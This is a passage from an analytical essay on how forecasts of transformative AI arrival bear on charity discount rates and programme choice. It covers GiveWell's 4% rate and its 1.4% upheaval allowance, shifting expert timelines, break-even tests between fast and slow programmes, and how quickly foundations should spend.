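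Halstead built a forecast for top-expert-dominating AI in much the same way. Halstead took the simulated histories from the AI Futures Project's model and reweighted them to match a personal forecast for the automated coder. Halstead also gave each history a maximum gap between the two milestones, with equal chances of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, and gave a quarter of them a minimum gap of six months. A charity evaluator could treat the diffusion lag similarly, by pairing each arrival date with its own lag instead of averaging dates and lags separately.

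### How much the forecasts have moved

All of this takes published forecasts as its starting point, and those forecasts have changed enormously. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs the median dates that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of its forecasters, have given for AGI since 2018:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
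|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's 2018 entry is a rough inference from a 30% chance by 2040, but the general pattern is clear. With a constant hazard and no lag, Lifland's July 2022 median implies that deworming keeps 0.52 of its value. The figure fell to 0.13 in December 2024 and rose to 0.17 in January 2026. Even with no new evidence about deworming itself, an evaluator who relied on Lifland alone would have cut its value by three-quarters between July 2022 and December 2024.

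The dates soon moved again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), faster progress in coding brought both forecasters' medians for top-expert-dominating AI forward by about a year and a half in three months. In August the team made only small changes, and felt somewhat more confident because three forecasting methods gave similar dates. Less than three months later, METR released a report on Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI had caused a 1.7-fold acceleration. Their most aggressive August model forecast had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

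Forecasts from large surveys have also moved unevenly. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median date for AI that can do every task moved only one year, from 2061 to 2060. A year later, Grace and colleagues found that it had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. That revision reduces the share of its value that deworming keeps from 0.61 to 0.47.

Surveys of different researchers can give similar forecasts even when individual researchers have changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a median of 2060 for human-level AI, close to the 2058 from a 2016 survey. But the forecast from researchers who answered both surveys moved from 2062 to 2076.

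Superforecasters have recently raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel twice, nine months apart, to rate on a ten-point scale how large AI's impact will be by 2040. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 points and the experts' by 0.20. Participants revised in both directions, with 15% raising their forecasts by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

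FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks about 15 forecasters. Most moved their dates earlier from 2023 to 2025, and several then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. FutureSearch points out that someone who follows the rules of probability shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. An evaluator who feels sure that next year's forecasts will be earlier should move the curve earlier now.

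Frequent revisions don't by themselves justify a higher or lower persistence factor. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the current curve already allows for later changes of mind in both directions. But when an event the forecaster gave less than a 4% chance happens within three months, the forecast was probably too narrow. The remedy is to spread the weights over a wider range of curves, including some the forecaster considers unlikely.

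### How to weight forecasters who disagree

Adopting the median expert's forecast would discard much of the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between people. A typical expert's range of dates captures only the first half. Grace and colleagues captured both halves by averaging the respondents' whole curves, as the rule at the start of this section requires.

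Forecasters with similar medians can still disagree about the later years, which matter most to a slow programme. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave medians for the automated coder that were just over two years apart: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). But the dates by which they were 90% confident it would have arrived were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070, respectively.

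The longest timeline therefore has the most influence on a slow programme's value. With equal weights on the reference curves, deworming keeps 0.33 of its value, of which the long curve supplies 63% and the short curve only 6%. Even with 90% of the weight on the short curve and 10% on the long one, more than half of the remaining value comes from the long one. Putting half the weight on the long curve and a quarter on each of the others raises the result to 0.41, while putting half on the short curve lowers it to 0.27.

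Weighting forecasts equally is a reasonable start, but forecasters who share a model or read each other's work shouldn't count as independent. Together, the three AI Futures forecasts deserve more weight than one person's, but much less than three independent forecasts. Kokotajlo, for example, chose a key number in the August model partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher.

Who becomes a forecaster may also skew the forecasts. In 2021 Lifland leaned towards later dates, reasoning that people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. This was sensible, but Lifland's dates later moved earlier by decades. Grace and colleagues warn that their own respondents know AI well but may have no particular skill at forecasting. An evaluator could give half the weight to people who study AI timelines closely and half to broader panels, then check how much the answer changes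 with a different split.

New evidence should shift the weights towards the curves that made that evidence more likely. After five years without transformative AI, the short curve's weight falls from 33% to 23%. Lifland and colleagues applied this principle in November by keeping only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of the current acceleration, which moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. They then added the requirement that AI's contribution was 1.2-fold in May. This moved the date later because it implied slower growth than in most of the remaining histories.

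This filtering can only choose among histories that the model contains. If the model assigned the evidence a very low probability, the few histories that match it may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues were also looking for faults in the model at the same time, which is another reason to keep some weight on forecasts made by different methods.

Before assigning any weight, the evaluator should check which question the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after a reader found that the institute had misinterpreted a question, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its expert panel. The question had asked people to predict how others would judge AI's progress, not to say what they themselves expected to happen.

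### Are these probabilities too soft to use?

Many evaluators would rather leave AI out than rely on such unstable numbers. In the forum thread *Curious if GWWC takes into account existential risk*, a researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, explained that the organisation had discounted future donations at 3.5% a year as its best guess and 5% as a conservative alternative. The researcher thought further work on existential risk and the other considerations would still have left "considerable uncertainty", so the organisation deferred to the Treasury's Green Book guidance.

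There is good evidence that the probabilities are unstable. Under the forecasts from the survey by Grace and colleagues, deworming keeps 0.47 of its value if we use the one for tasks and 0.81 if we use the one for occupations, although respondents may have had the same future in mind for both. One person's views can also shift. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecaster corrected their comparison of their views with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's after checking their own numbers, and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

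But a calculation that leaves AI out also assumes a survival curve, one that stays at 100% every year. That means a hazard of zero, a far stronger claim than any forecast in this section. OscarD suspected that GiveWell was "dissenting unintentionally" from AI researchers in this way. GiveWell already accepts rough probabilities when it has no better ones, since the 1.4 percentage points it allows for upheavals came from one researcher's judgement.

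The evaluator can compare the errors that would result from using the equal-weight average of 0.33 and from ignoring AI. If the short curve is correct, the average overvalues deworming almost sixfold, while ignoring AI overvalues it 17-fold. If the medium curve is correct, the average is about right, and ignoring AI overvalues deworming threefold. If the long curve is correct, the average undervalues deworming by a factor of 1.9, while ignoring AI overvalues it by a factor of only 1.6. Someone confident that transformative AI is at least 40 years away would therefore do slightly better to ignore it than to use equal weights, but would do better still to apply the long curve itself, which takes no more effort.

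The probabilities are too uncertain to justify much precision. A result of 0.334 is no more informative than "about a third", and a small difference in persistence factors shouldn't decide between two programmes.

### Report the range and what drives it

The average is the right figure for a funder who wants to do the most expected good, but it conceals what the evaluator is unsure about. A useful report gives the average, the result under each arrival curve, and the effect of changing each important input. For deworming with the three outcomes, equal weights and no correlation, the average is 0.60. Changing one input at a time gives these ranges:

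| Input | Change | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival curve | Short; long | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Income gain under abundance | None survives; all survives | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Chances of abundance and slow change | 70% and 20%; 20% and 70% | 0.50 to 0.76 |
| Lag under abundance | None; 15 years | 0.57 to 0.69 |
| Weights on the curves | Half on short; half on long | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Correlation between date and outcome | Early arrival brings rapid change; the reverse | 0.55 to 0.65 |
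| Chance of catastrophe | 30%; 1% | 0.54 to 0.63 |

An evaluator could report that deworming keeps about 60% of its value, or between roughly 40% and 80% depending on when transformative AI arrives. This range shows expected values under different assumptions and is not a confidence interval. The actual outcome could lie outside it, since a catastrophe in year 5 would leave deworming with no value.

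The arrival curve has the widest range partly because the short and long curves are so far apart. People who disagree only about how to weight the curves are arguing over a much smaller range, 0.55 to 0.65.

Changing one input at a time also hides how the inputs interact. If abundance comes through higher wages, so that deworming's whole income gain continues afterward, deworming keeps 0.85 of its value on the short curve and 0.95 on the long one. The range due to the arrival date shrinks from 0.38 to 0.10.

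## Test the discount rates that evaluators already use

An evaluator with a survival curve for AI often has to combine it with a discount rate that someone else chose. GiveWell's 4% rate is the first to check, partly because other organisations copy it. Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, told Rethink Priorities that it defers to GiveWell's rate in all cases.

### What the 4% consists of

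GiveWell (2020) explains the rate in an internal document that it calls rough and not formally vetted. James Snowden, the main researcher, considered five reasons to discount and assigned a positive rate to three of them.

| Component | Yearly rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improving circumstances | 1.7% | People will be richer, so a given percentage rise in income will add less to their welfare |
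| Compounding non-monetary benefits | 0.9% | Lower stress and better nutrition now may lead to further gains later |
| Temporal uncertainty | 1.4% | A major event or long-term change may stop the benefit from arriving |
| Time preference of recipients, and of donors | 0% each | GiveWell did not accept either as a further reason to discount |

The 1.4% came from Snowden's judgement. It covers major changes in economic structure, catastrophes and political instability, but not the chance that the recipient dies early, which GiveWell counts elsewhere. An earlier 2018 GiveWell note put the yearly chance of a change that would nullify deworming at about 0.5% and called this "an intuitive feeling". The note, which Joshi (2022) quotes in *SoGive review of GiveWell's discount rates*, gives examples that include human extinction and "radically different labor markets", either of which AI could cause.

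The 0.9% was a compromise. Snowden told Rethink Priorities that it began as 1.9%, to reflect the returns people can earn by investing money they receive early. Long-term evidence on cash transfers weakened that argument, and Snowden wanted to drop it. A colleague, Caitlin McGugan, thought other benefits might still compound, so they halved the figure. McGugan preferred a total rate of 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

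The possibility of transformative AI belongs mainly in the 1.4%, but it could also affect the 1.7%. GiveWell derived the 1.7% from income growth of 3% a year and eta, which measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. When eta is 1, a 5% raise is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. GiveWell used 1.59, which makes the raise worth less to the rich person. If AI raised everyone's wages twentyfold, a 5% wage advantage from deworming would keep about 17% of its value with GiveWell's eta, but all of it with an eta of 1.

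As of late 2026, GiveWell does not appear to have changed its 4% discount rate. GiveWell (2026), updated in September, describes a new benchmark for comparing programmes and a funding bar of six times that benchmark, but no new rate.

### GiveWell discounts income and deaths differently

The 4% rate applies to increases in consumption, meaning what people buy and use. Most of these increases come from the higher adult incomes that GiveWell expects when children avoid malaria, worms or vitamin A deficiency. The rate also applies to the later benefits of cash transfers.

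Sources disagree about deaths. GiveWell stated in 2020 that it did not discount mortality benefits, while Rethink Priorities reported in 2023 that it discounted health at the 1.4% temporal uncertainty rate. GiveWell's *New Incentives (Conditional Cash Transfers to Increase Infant Vaccination)* (2024) helps to settle the matter, because it values deaths prevented soon and deaths prevented much later separately. The programme pays parents in northern Nigeria to have their babies vaccinated. In Bauchi state, its modelled benefits break down as follows:

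| Benefit | Share of modelled value | Yearly discount |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented before age five | 63% | None |
| Deaths prevented later in life | 12% | 0.5% |
| Higher income in adulthood | 21% | 4% |
| Extra spending from the cash itself | 5% | None needed, since it arrives at once |

The 2020 statement is therefore right about young children's deaths, but deaths that a vaccine prevents years later are an exception. This exception dates back to at least 2022, when Joshi noticed the 0.5% rate. Neither GiveWell document applies 1.4% to deaths.

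The 0.5% allows for unforeseen events, but AI could also affect the estimate of later deaths through medical progress. GiveWell assumes that the diseases these vaccines prevent will become less deadly, and cuts the expected deaths between ages 50 and 74 by 60%. Those deaths are about 60 years away, so the cut equals a further discount of about 1.5% a year. An evaluator who adds a survival curve for AI-designed cures should first reduce the 60% cut, to avoid counting the same medical progress twice.

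### The 2022 argument with current forecasts

In October 2022, OscarD argued that 1.4% was too low for anyone who took AI forecasts seriously. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had just given a median of 2040 for transformative AI, and the median in a survey of 738 experts was 2059. If the chance of arrival was the same each year, those dates implied yearly chances of 3.8% and 1.9%.

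Cotra's 3.8% exceeded GiveWell's 1.4% by 2.4 percentage points. OscarD rounded the difference up to 3 points because GiveWell had presumably meant much of its 1.4% to cover dangers other than AI. This gave a total rate of 7%, and the same reasoning gave 5% for the survey. Both totals include roughly half a percentage point for wars, pandemics and all other dangers besides AI.

Those forecasts are now four years old. The table repeats the calculation with two forecasts from 2026, Erdil's median for full automation and the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median for AGI. It leaves 0.6 points for other dangers.

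| Forecast | Median | Yearly chance | Total discount rate | Cut in deworming's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | 2040 | 3.8% | 7% | 45% |
| Expert survey, 2022 | 2059 | 1.9% | 5% | 19% |
| Erdil, 2026 | 2040 | 5.2% | 8.4% | 58% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2057 | 2.2% | 5.4% | 26% |

Erdil expects slower progress than many forecasters, yet this forecast leads to a larger cut than Cotra's did, because the same median year is now 13 years away instead of 18.

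All four cuts assume that the whole income gain ends when AI arrives. OscarD conceded that this assumption was too strong after readers pointed out that AI would take time to spread. With a ten-year lag, Erdil's forecast reduces deworming's value by about a third.

For GiveWell's top charities, the choice of rate matters much less. When Kokotajlo asked GiveWell how a discount rate of roughly 10% would change its recommendations, GiveWell replied that it didn't expect its list of top charities to change, although some funding gaps would look less cost-effective than others. Joshi tried a 10% rate in GiveWell's 2022 model. Measured against cash transfers, deworming charities lost 64–68% of their cost-effectiveness and the Against Malaria Foundation lost 14%. Keeping the 4% rate therefore does little harm while GiveWell mostly funds nets, malaria medicine and vaccines. The risk is greater for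 an organisation that uses GiveWell's rate to evaluate programmes whose benefits arrive slowly.

### What would make 1.4% correct?

A discount rate can also be converted into a median arrival date for AI. If the whole 1.4% were for AI, and AI's arrival ended every benefit at once, the median would be about 49 years away, around 2075. If only half of the 1.4% were for AI, it would be 99 years away.

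The 1.4% rate is closer to the expert panel's forecast than these medians suggest, at least for the next decade or so. It implies a 16% chance of arrival by 2039, compared with the panel's 20%. By 2065 the gap is much wider, at 41% compared with 60%, and the income gains from deworming continue for another decade after that.

A very late arrival isn't the only possible defence of the 1.4%. A rate of 1.4% alone leaves deworming with 0.68 of its undiscounted value, and several other sets of beliefs lead to the same result:

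| Median arrival | What happens to the income gain | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 49 years away | It ends completely | None |
| 31 years away (expert panel) | It ends completely | About 10 years |
| 13 years away (Erdil) | It ends completely | About 21 years |
| 22 years away | 10% chance of catastrophe, 50% of abundance that ends it, 40% of slow change that halves it | None, 5 years and 30 years, respectively |

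The last row uses the illustrative outcomes from the earlier deworming example, and none of its assumptions is extreme. Someone who expects AI soon could also find 1.4% too high. If abundance comes through higher wages and the whole income gain persists, deworming keeps 0.85 of its value even on the short curve.

The 1.4% is therefore defensible for deworming only if the evaluator holds one of these views and allots none of it to wars and political upheavals. If 0.5 percentage points cover those dangers, the median in the last row must be about 37 years away instead of 22. GiveWell gives no argument of this kind.

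Beliefs about AI that justify a 1.4% rate for deworming may justify a different rate for other programmes. Suppose an evaluator accepts Erdil's median and expects AI to take 21 years to reach poor workers. AI could still duplicate laboratory research almost immediately. The earlier research grant, which brings a discovery forward from year 25 to year 5, provides 16.2 years of benefit at 1.4%, but only 9.4 years with Erdil's median and no lag. The same evaluator would therefore need a rate of about 5% for the grant.

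### What other evaluators count

Published allowances for upheaval differ more than tenfold, mainly because they cover different events.

| Evaluator | Yearly allowance | What it covers | How it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 1.4% | Economic change, catastrophe, political instability | Constant |
| Open Philanthropy, as reported in 2023 | 0.225% | Human extinction | Only for horizons beyond 25 years |
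| Joshi | 2.3% | War, instability, pandemics, extinction caused by AI, other | Constant, with a small reduction for uncertainty |
| Giving What We Can | 1.0%, as part of 3.5% | The Treasury's general allowance for catastrophic risk | Constant |

Rethink Priorities tentatively recommended keeping the 1.4% figure because it seemed roughly in line with other estimates, which ranged from 0.1% to 2.3% among organisations linked to effective altruism. It had low confidence in this advice because it had spent little time on the question, and a thorough investigation was beyond the scope of its review.

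That comparison provides little support for the 1.4%. Most of the lower figures cover only extinction or a major catastrophe, so they leave out the possibility that AI makes a poor family rich. Rethink also found estimates of 1–2.2%, but these measure the risk that an individual dies, which GiveWell already counts separately. Open Philanthropy's rule also has a timing problem, because it applies no reduction to a programme whose benefits end within 25 years, although on the medium curve there is a 69% chance that transformative AI arrives in that time.

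Joshi, writing for the charity evaluator SoGive, estimated the allowance by adding up separate dangers. Nuclear weapons contributed 0.5 percentage points, other conflict 0.5, pandemics 1.0, AI 0.1 and everything else 0.2. Joshi replaced GiveWell's 1.4% with the resulting 2.3% and subtracted 0.1 points because the right rate is uncertain, which gave a total discount rate of 4.8%. This reduced the estimated value of deworming by about 15%. Joshi stressed that the 2.3% was a quick estimate by one member of the team and that more research could easily change it.

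Listing the dangers separately makes it easier to see what is wrong with the total. The pandemic figure starts from a 2% yearly chance of another pandemic like COVID-19 and assumes a 50% chance that such a pandemic would undo the programme. The figure should probably be much lower, because having been dewormed as a child still mattered after COVID-19.

The AI figure, by contrast, is too low. It comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance that AI causes extinction this century, so it omits futures in which people survive but the income gain stops mattering. For nuclear war and pandemics, Joshi multiplied the chance of the event by a 50% chance that it ends the benefit. Applying the same method to Erdil's forecast would give 2.6% for AI alone. The total discount rate would then be 7.3%, and deworming would lose about half its value.

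Joshi also noticed that GiveWell's allowance reduces the value of later income but not of a saved life, although extinction would cut that life short too. Joshi suggested applying the temporal uncertainty component to the person's remaining years, and suspected that the effect might be small. The size of the effect depends on which events the component includes. Extinction at 0.1% a year would take about 3% off 60 further years of life. The full 1.4% would take off a third, but applying it would be a mistake because the person would live through most of the events it covers.

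### Is 4.3% better than 4%?

Rethink Priorities mainly recommended raising the total rate to 4.3%. It proposed a growth forecast of 3.3% instead of 3% and corrected a small error in GiveWell's calculation. Together, these changes increased the component that accounts for improving circumstances to 2.0%. The higher total rate would reduce deworming's value by about 6%.

The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published its assessments of the Rethink report in January 2026. *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) supported the move to 4.3% but noted enormous uncertainty about the inputs. *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026) considered either constant rate reasonable for monetary benefits. It argued that the difference wasn't worth worrying about, since the right rate probably varies by at least that much between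 regions.

The second evaluator is right about the precision, but rounding errors of only 0.3 points don't show that the 1.4% is reliable. Replacing it with a current AI forecast could change the total by several points.

A more consequential disagreement concerns eta. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the evaluators disagreed with parts of the review's treatment of eta, and that one significant criticism was about applying a 4% discount rate to increases in the logarithm of consumption, which are percentage increases. If incomes grow by 3% a year, a constant percentage increase is worth more dollars each year, so discounting it at 4% is like discounting a fixed sum of dollars at about 7%.

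GiveWell also uses two values of eta in the same analysis, 1.59 to derive the 1.7% and 1 to value the income gains themselves. Rethink Priorities recommended choosing one value and pointed out that using 1 throughout would remove the 1.7% and lower the total rate to 2.3%. An evaluator who plans to add an AI discount should resolve this inconsistency first, because eta also determines how much AI-driven wage growth reduces the value of the gains.

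### Giving What We Can's 3.5%

Giving What We Can was valuing future donations, so for its purposes a nullifying event is one that leaves nothing useful to spend them on. That could happen even if every past health programme kept its benefits. Coefficient Giving, for example, thinks transformative AI could reduce the need for global health donations by making the world much richer.

The forum user Phib asked whether the organisation's impact evaluation allowed for existential risk. A researcher there calculated that Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over a century implies only about 0.2% a year. The researcher thought changes in charities' cost-effectiveness mattered more, and that finding better giving opportunities could even cancel out a high existential risk.

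The 3.5% discount rate that Giving What We Can adopted is easy to explain, but the Treasury designed it for British public spending. Its largest component, 2.0 percentage points, is based on beneficiaries' incomes growing at a British rate. Another 1.0 point is for catastrophic risk. If all of that were for AI, it would imply a median of 69 years until transformative AI arrives.

At 3.5%, a $100 donation due in 20 years counts as $50 today. The medium curve gives a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives before then. If its arrival left nothing useful for the donation to buy, the $100 would be worth $20 today, or $24 after removing the 1.0 point from the discount rate to avoid double counting. But the donation could also become more valuable, for example if AI produces cheap cures that somebody still has to pay to deliver. A forecast of what donations will be able to buy would therefore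 be more useful than a general discount rate.

### Replace the 1.4%

The simplest way to fix GiveWell's rate for income gains is to split its 1.4% component. An evaluator can keep 2.6% for the other two components, add 0.5% for upheavals unrelated to AI, and account for AI with a survival curve. The table applies this method to deworming, using the same three outcomes, lags and surviving shares as before. It shows the benefit in equivalent years of undiscounted income gains.

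| Method | Benefit | Change from GiveWell's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's 4% | 14.7 years | |
| Short curve | 8.3 years | −44% |
| Medium curve | 11.8 years | −20% |
| Long curve | 14.9 years | +1% |
| Equal weight on the three curves | 11.7 years | −21% |
| Medium curve, with the whole gain surviving abundance | 16.6 years | +13% |

GiveWell's 4% rate is almost exactly right for someone who accepts these outcomes and thinks the median arrival date for transformative AI is 40 years away. With equal weights on the three curves, using that rate overvalues deworming by about a quarter. If abundance comes through higher wages, 4% is too high even on the medium curve.

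## Use the result to choose programmes and pace spending

Overvaluing deworming by a quarter doesn't change a funding decision if deworming is much better or much worse than the alternatives. A funder can check whether the AI discount matters by working out how much better than the fast programme the slow one must look before the discount to match it afterwards.

### The break-even test

Let *V* be a programme's benefit per dollar before the AI discount and *P* its persistence factor. The slow programme is the better buy if

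*V*(slow) / *V*(fast) > *P*(fast) / *P*(slow)

On the medium curve, the three-year health programme keeps 0.93 of its value and deworming keeps 0.31. Deworming is therefore worth choosing over the health programme only if it looks at least 3.0 times as good per dollar before the discount. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other curves and assumptions.

| What AI's arrival does | Short curve | Medium curve | Long curve |
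|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the whole benefit at once | 13.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Ends the whole benefit ten years later | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10% catastrophe, 50% abundance, 40% slow change, with the earlier lags and surviving shares | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The 13.8 is so high mostly because of the assumption that AI wipes out the income gain everywhere on the day it arrives. Using the three outcomes instead, a slow programme that looks 2.4 times as good can compete even if the median arrival date is five years away.

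The first row also leaves out ordinary discounting. GiveWell's figures already discount later income at 4% a year, so a funder who starts from them needs lower thresholds of 8.9, 2.4 and 1.4.

A funder with a fixed bar for cost-effectiveness has to discount the bar as well as the programmes. GiveWell lowered its bar this year from eight times its benchmark to six, which may add about $90 million in grants (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). Suppose the weakest programme it funds is a net campaign at exactly six times the benchmark. On the medium curve, nets keep 0.76 of their value, so the bar falls to about 4.6. Deworming keeps 0.39, so it would need to start at about 12 times the benchmark to meet that bar. If the funder discounted deworming but left the bar at six, deworming would need to start at about 15 times.

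### The arrival date at which a ranking flips

A funder who knows how much better the slow programme looks can also run the test in reverse to find the median arrival date at which the two programmes tie. If deworming looks three times as good as the health programme, it falls short at a median of 10 years, where the threshold is 4.6, but comes out ahead at 20 years, where the threshold is 2.3. The ranking changes at about 15 years, where the threshold is just under 3.0. A spreadsheet's goal-seek function can find this date in one step.

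| How much better the slow programme looks before the discount | Median at which the ranking flips, no lag | With a ten-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 44 years | 28 years |
| 2 times | 25 years | 15 years |
| 3 times | 15 years | 8 years |
| 5 times | 9 years | 4 years |
| 10 times | 6 years | 1 year |

Erdil's median for full automation is 13 years away, and the expert panel's median for AGI is about 31. At a threefold advantage, deworming is the better choice on either date if AI's effects take ten years. If the effects are immediate, deworming is still better on the panel's date, but the health programme is better on Erdil's. This funder would learn more from studying how AI spreads to poor countries than from choosing between Erdil and the panel.

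The economist Tyler Cowen sorted programmes differently in a column in the Taipei Times (2024). Cowen argued that if AI eventually lets people live ten years longer, it is more valuable today to prevent lifelong harms, such as the damage lead poisoning does to children's brains. Reversible problems become less urgent, because something that costs $10 billion to fix now might cost $5 billion in a decade. This argument usefully corrects a test based on income, which would treat lead poisoning as lost earnings and discount it as heavily as deworming, although an undamaged mind may still be worth having when nobody needs to work. But the benefit of waiting to fix reversible problems is smaller than the financial saving suggests, because people keep suffering from them in the meantime.

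### Cook's model of a foundation's budget

The break-even test tells a funder where one dollar should go. A foundation also has to decide how many dollars to spend this year and how many to keep. Cook (2022), in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, built a model that answers both questions together. "Neartermists" here means people who work on or give to global health or animal welfare. The model has five parts:

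1. **Money.** The foundation has a sum *M* that earns interest at rate *r* and shrinks as the foundation spends *x*_F on fast interventions and *x*_S on slow ones: d*M*/d*t* = *rM* − *x*_F − *x*_S.
2. **Slow interventions.** Spending on these adds to a stock, *B*, which produces benefits every year and wears off at rate *λ*: d*B*/d*t* = *c*_S *x*_S^(*α*_S) − *λB*. An exponent *α* below 1 means that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
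3. **Fast interventions.** These produce (*c*_F *x*_F)^(*α*_F) immediately and nothing afterwards.
4. **The arrival curve.** The model multiplies each year's total benefit by the chance that AGI has not arrived, and by a further discount *e*^(−*kt*) for other risks.
5. **A warning.** With some probability, the foundation learns one year ahead that AGI is coming and spends everything it has left on fast interventions.

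A computer then searches for the spending schedule that produces the most benefit. If the hazard *h* of AI's arrival is constant, one unit added to the slow stock is worth 1/(*λ* + *k* + *h*) years of its initial benefit, so a higher hazard lowers the unit's value just as faster depreciation would.

Cook gives two examples that differ only in how soon AGI is likely to arrive. The first has a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061, while the second has 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040. In both, the best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but a quarter as much over the long run before discounting. Money grows at 5% a year, the discount for other risks is 3%, returns diminish equally for both kinds of spending, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The foundation funds both kinds in both examples, but spends more on fast interventions when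 AGI is likely to come sooner.

The change is gradual because of the parameters, which imply that the effects of slow interventions wear off at about 5% a year. At equal levels of spending, an extra dollar for slow interventions still does about 70% more good than one for fast interventions in the first example, and about 25% more in the second. The foundation also funds fast interventions because it runs out of good slow ones. If quadrupling the spending on either kind doubles its benefit, fast interventions should get about a quarter of the first year's budget in the first example and two-fifths in the second. They would get more than half only if the hazard were above roughly 12% a year, a median arrival time of less than six years.

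Cook built the model as an illustration and warns that it is fragile and sensitive to its inputs. It compresses the arrival curve into a finite period, which creates an artificial jump. Cook calls its treatment of the other risks "slapdash". The model also treats opportunities to do good as constant, though malaria nets will do less good if a vaccine works well.

The warning deserves the most suspicion. If returns diminish as in the example above, spending ten years' budget in one year would achieve only about three times as much as a normal year's spending, and only if charities can absorb the money. In a later exchange under ScienceMon's *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), Cook agreed that dumping money at the last minute is "a bit silly" but still thought it reasonable to spend at a higher rate and save less.

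A warning might instead justify cheaper versions of familiar programmes. A commenter on Cook's post suggested mosquito nets that cost much less but last only a year, and a year of HIV treatment where lifetime treatment would cost too much. That year of treatment would save patients' lives if safe superintelligence then cured them.

### Choosing faster programmes and spending sooner

Short timelines reduce the later benefits of a programme funded today, which is a reason to choose faster programmes. They also reduce the good that saved money can do, which is a reason to spend sooner. These two effects need not go together. A child saved by a bed net keeps nearly all of the benefit after AI arrives, so a funder of nets has little reason to switch programmes. But if the funder sets money aside for nets in 2040, there may be no malaria left to prevent by then. By contrast, a government agency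 that has to spend its budget by March can choose faster programmes but can't change when it spends the money.

The simplest check for a funder who can save is to compare the return on investment with the hazard. A dollar invested at 5% a year grows to $1.63 in ten years. If AI's arrival would leave nothing useful to buy, the expected value of that investment is $0.41 on the short curve, $1.03 on the medium curve, where interest almost exactly offsets the risk, and $1.37 on the long curve.

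*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) turns an arrival curve into a yearly budget. If money were certain to stop mattering in five years, Dickens would give 20% of the original fund each year. If it were certain to stop mattering in ten, he would give 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, Dickens puts half the fund on each plan, giving 15% of the original fund a year for five years and then 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution whose median is seven years, the first year's share is about 20%.

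The same rule gives a first-year share of about 30% on the short reference curve, 15% on the medium and 7% on the long. Dickens recommends recalculating before each donation, because another year without transformative AI changes the odds.

Dickens left investment returns out of the model. OscarD objected that funds betting on AI might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens, who assumes about 5%, replied that a few years of very high returns are poor evidence of future returns.

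Models of spending on AI safety also give different spending rates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* reports a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even on an aggressive timeline. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, recommend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. But in most of their cases, the best schedule is only 5–15% better than spending only the interest. If global health is similar, a funder can lose more by choosing the wrong programme than by spending at the wrong speed.

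### Coefficient Giving's $1 billion

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge and gives expected future funding as the main reason. If other donors are about to fill the best funding gaps, a funder with cash does more good by filling them now, and charities that grow today will be able to use the later funding. Coefficient Giving also halved its cost-effectiveness bar and will now pay up to $100 to save a year of healthy life.

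AI timelines were a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving thinks that safe transformative AI could reduce the need for global health giving, so a higher chance of it, or an earlier date, is a reason to spend a fixed sum faster. This argument is about the pace of spending and doesn't require choosing different programmes. GiveWell's announcement doesn't mention AI timelines. But one GiveWell employee, writing personally in the discussion *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell*, thought AI did affect the choice of programmes, because growing worry about transformative AI had made quick impact more attractive than bets on the future.

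Nobody can infer an arrival date from the $1 billion. Coefficient Giving reports that two of its leaders, Alexander Berger and Otis Reid, have different timelines, but it doesn't give either. But Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected AGI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had, and that continued fast progress now looked like the default.

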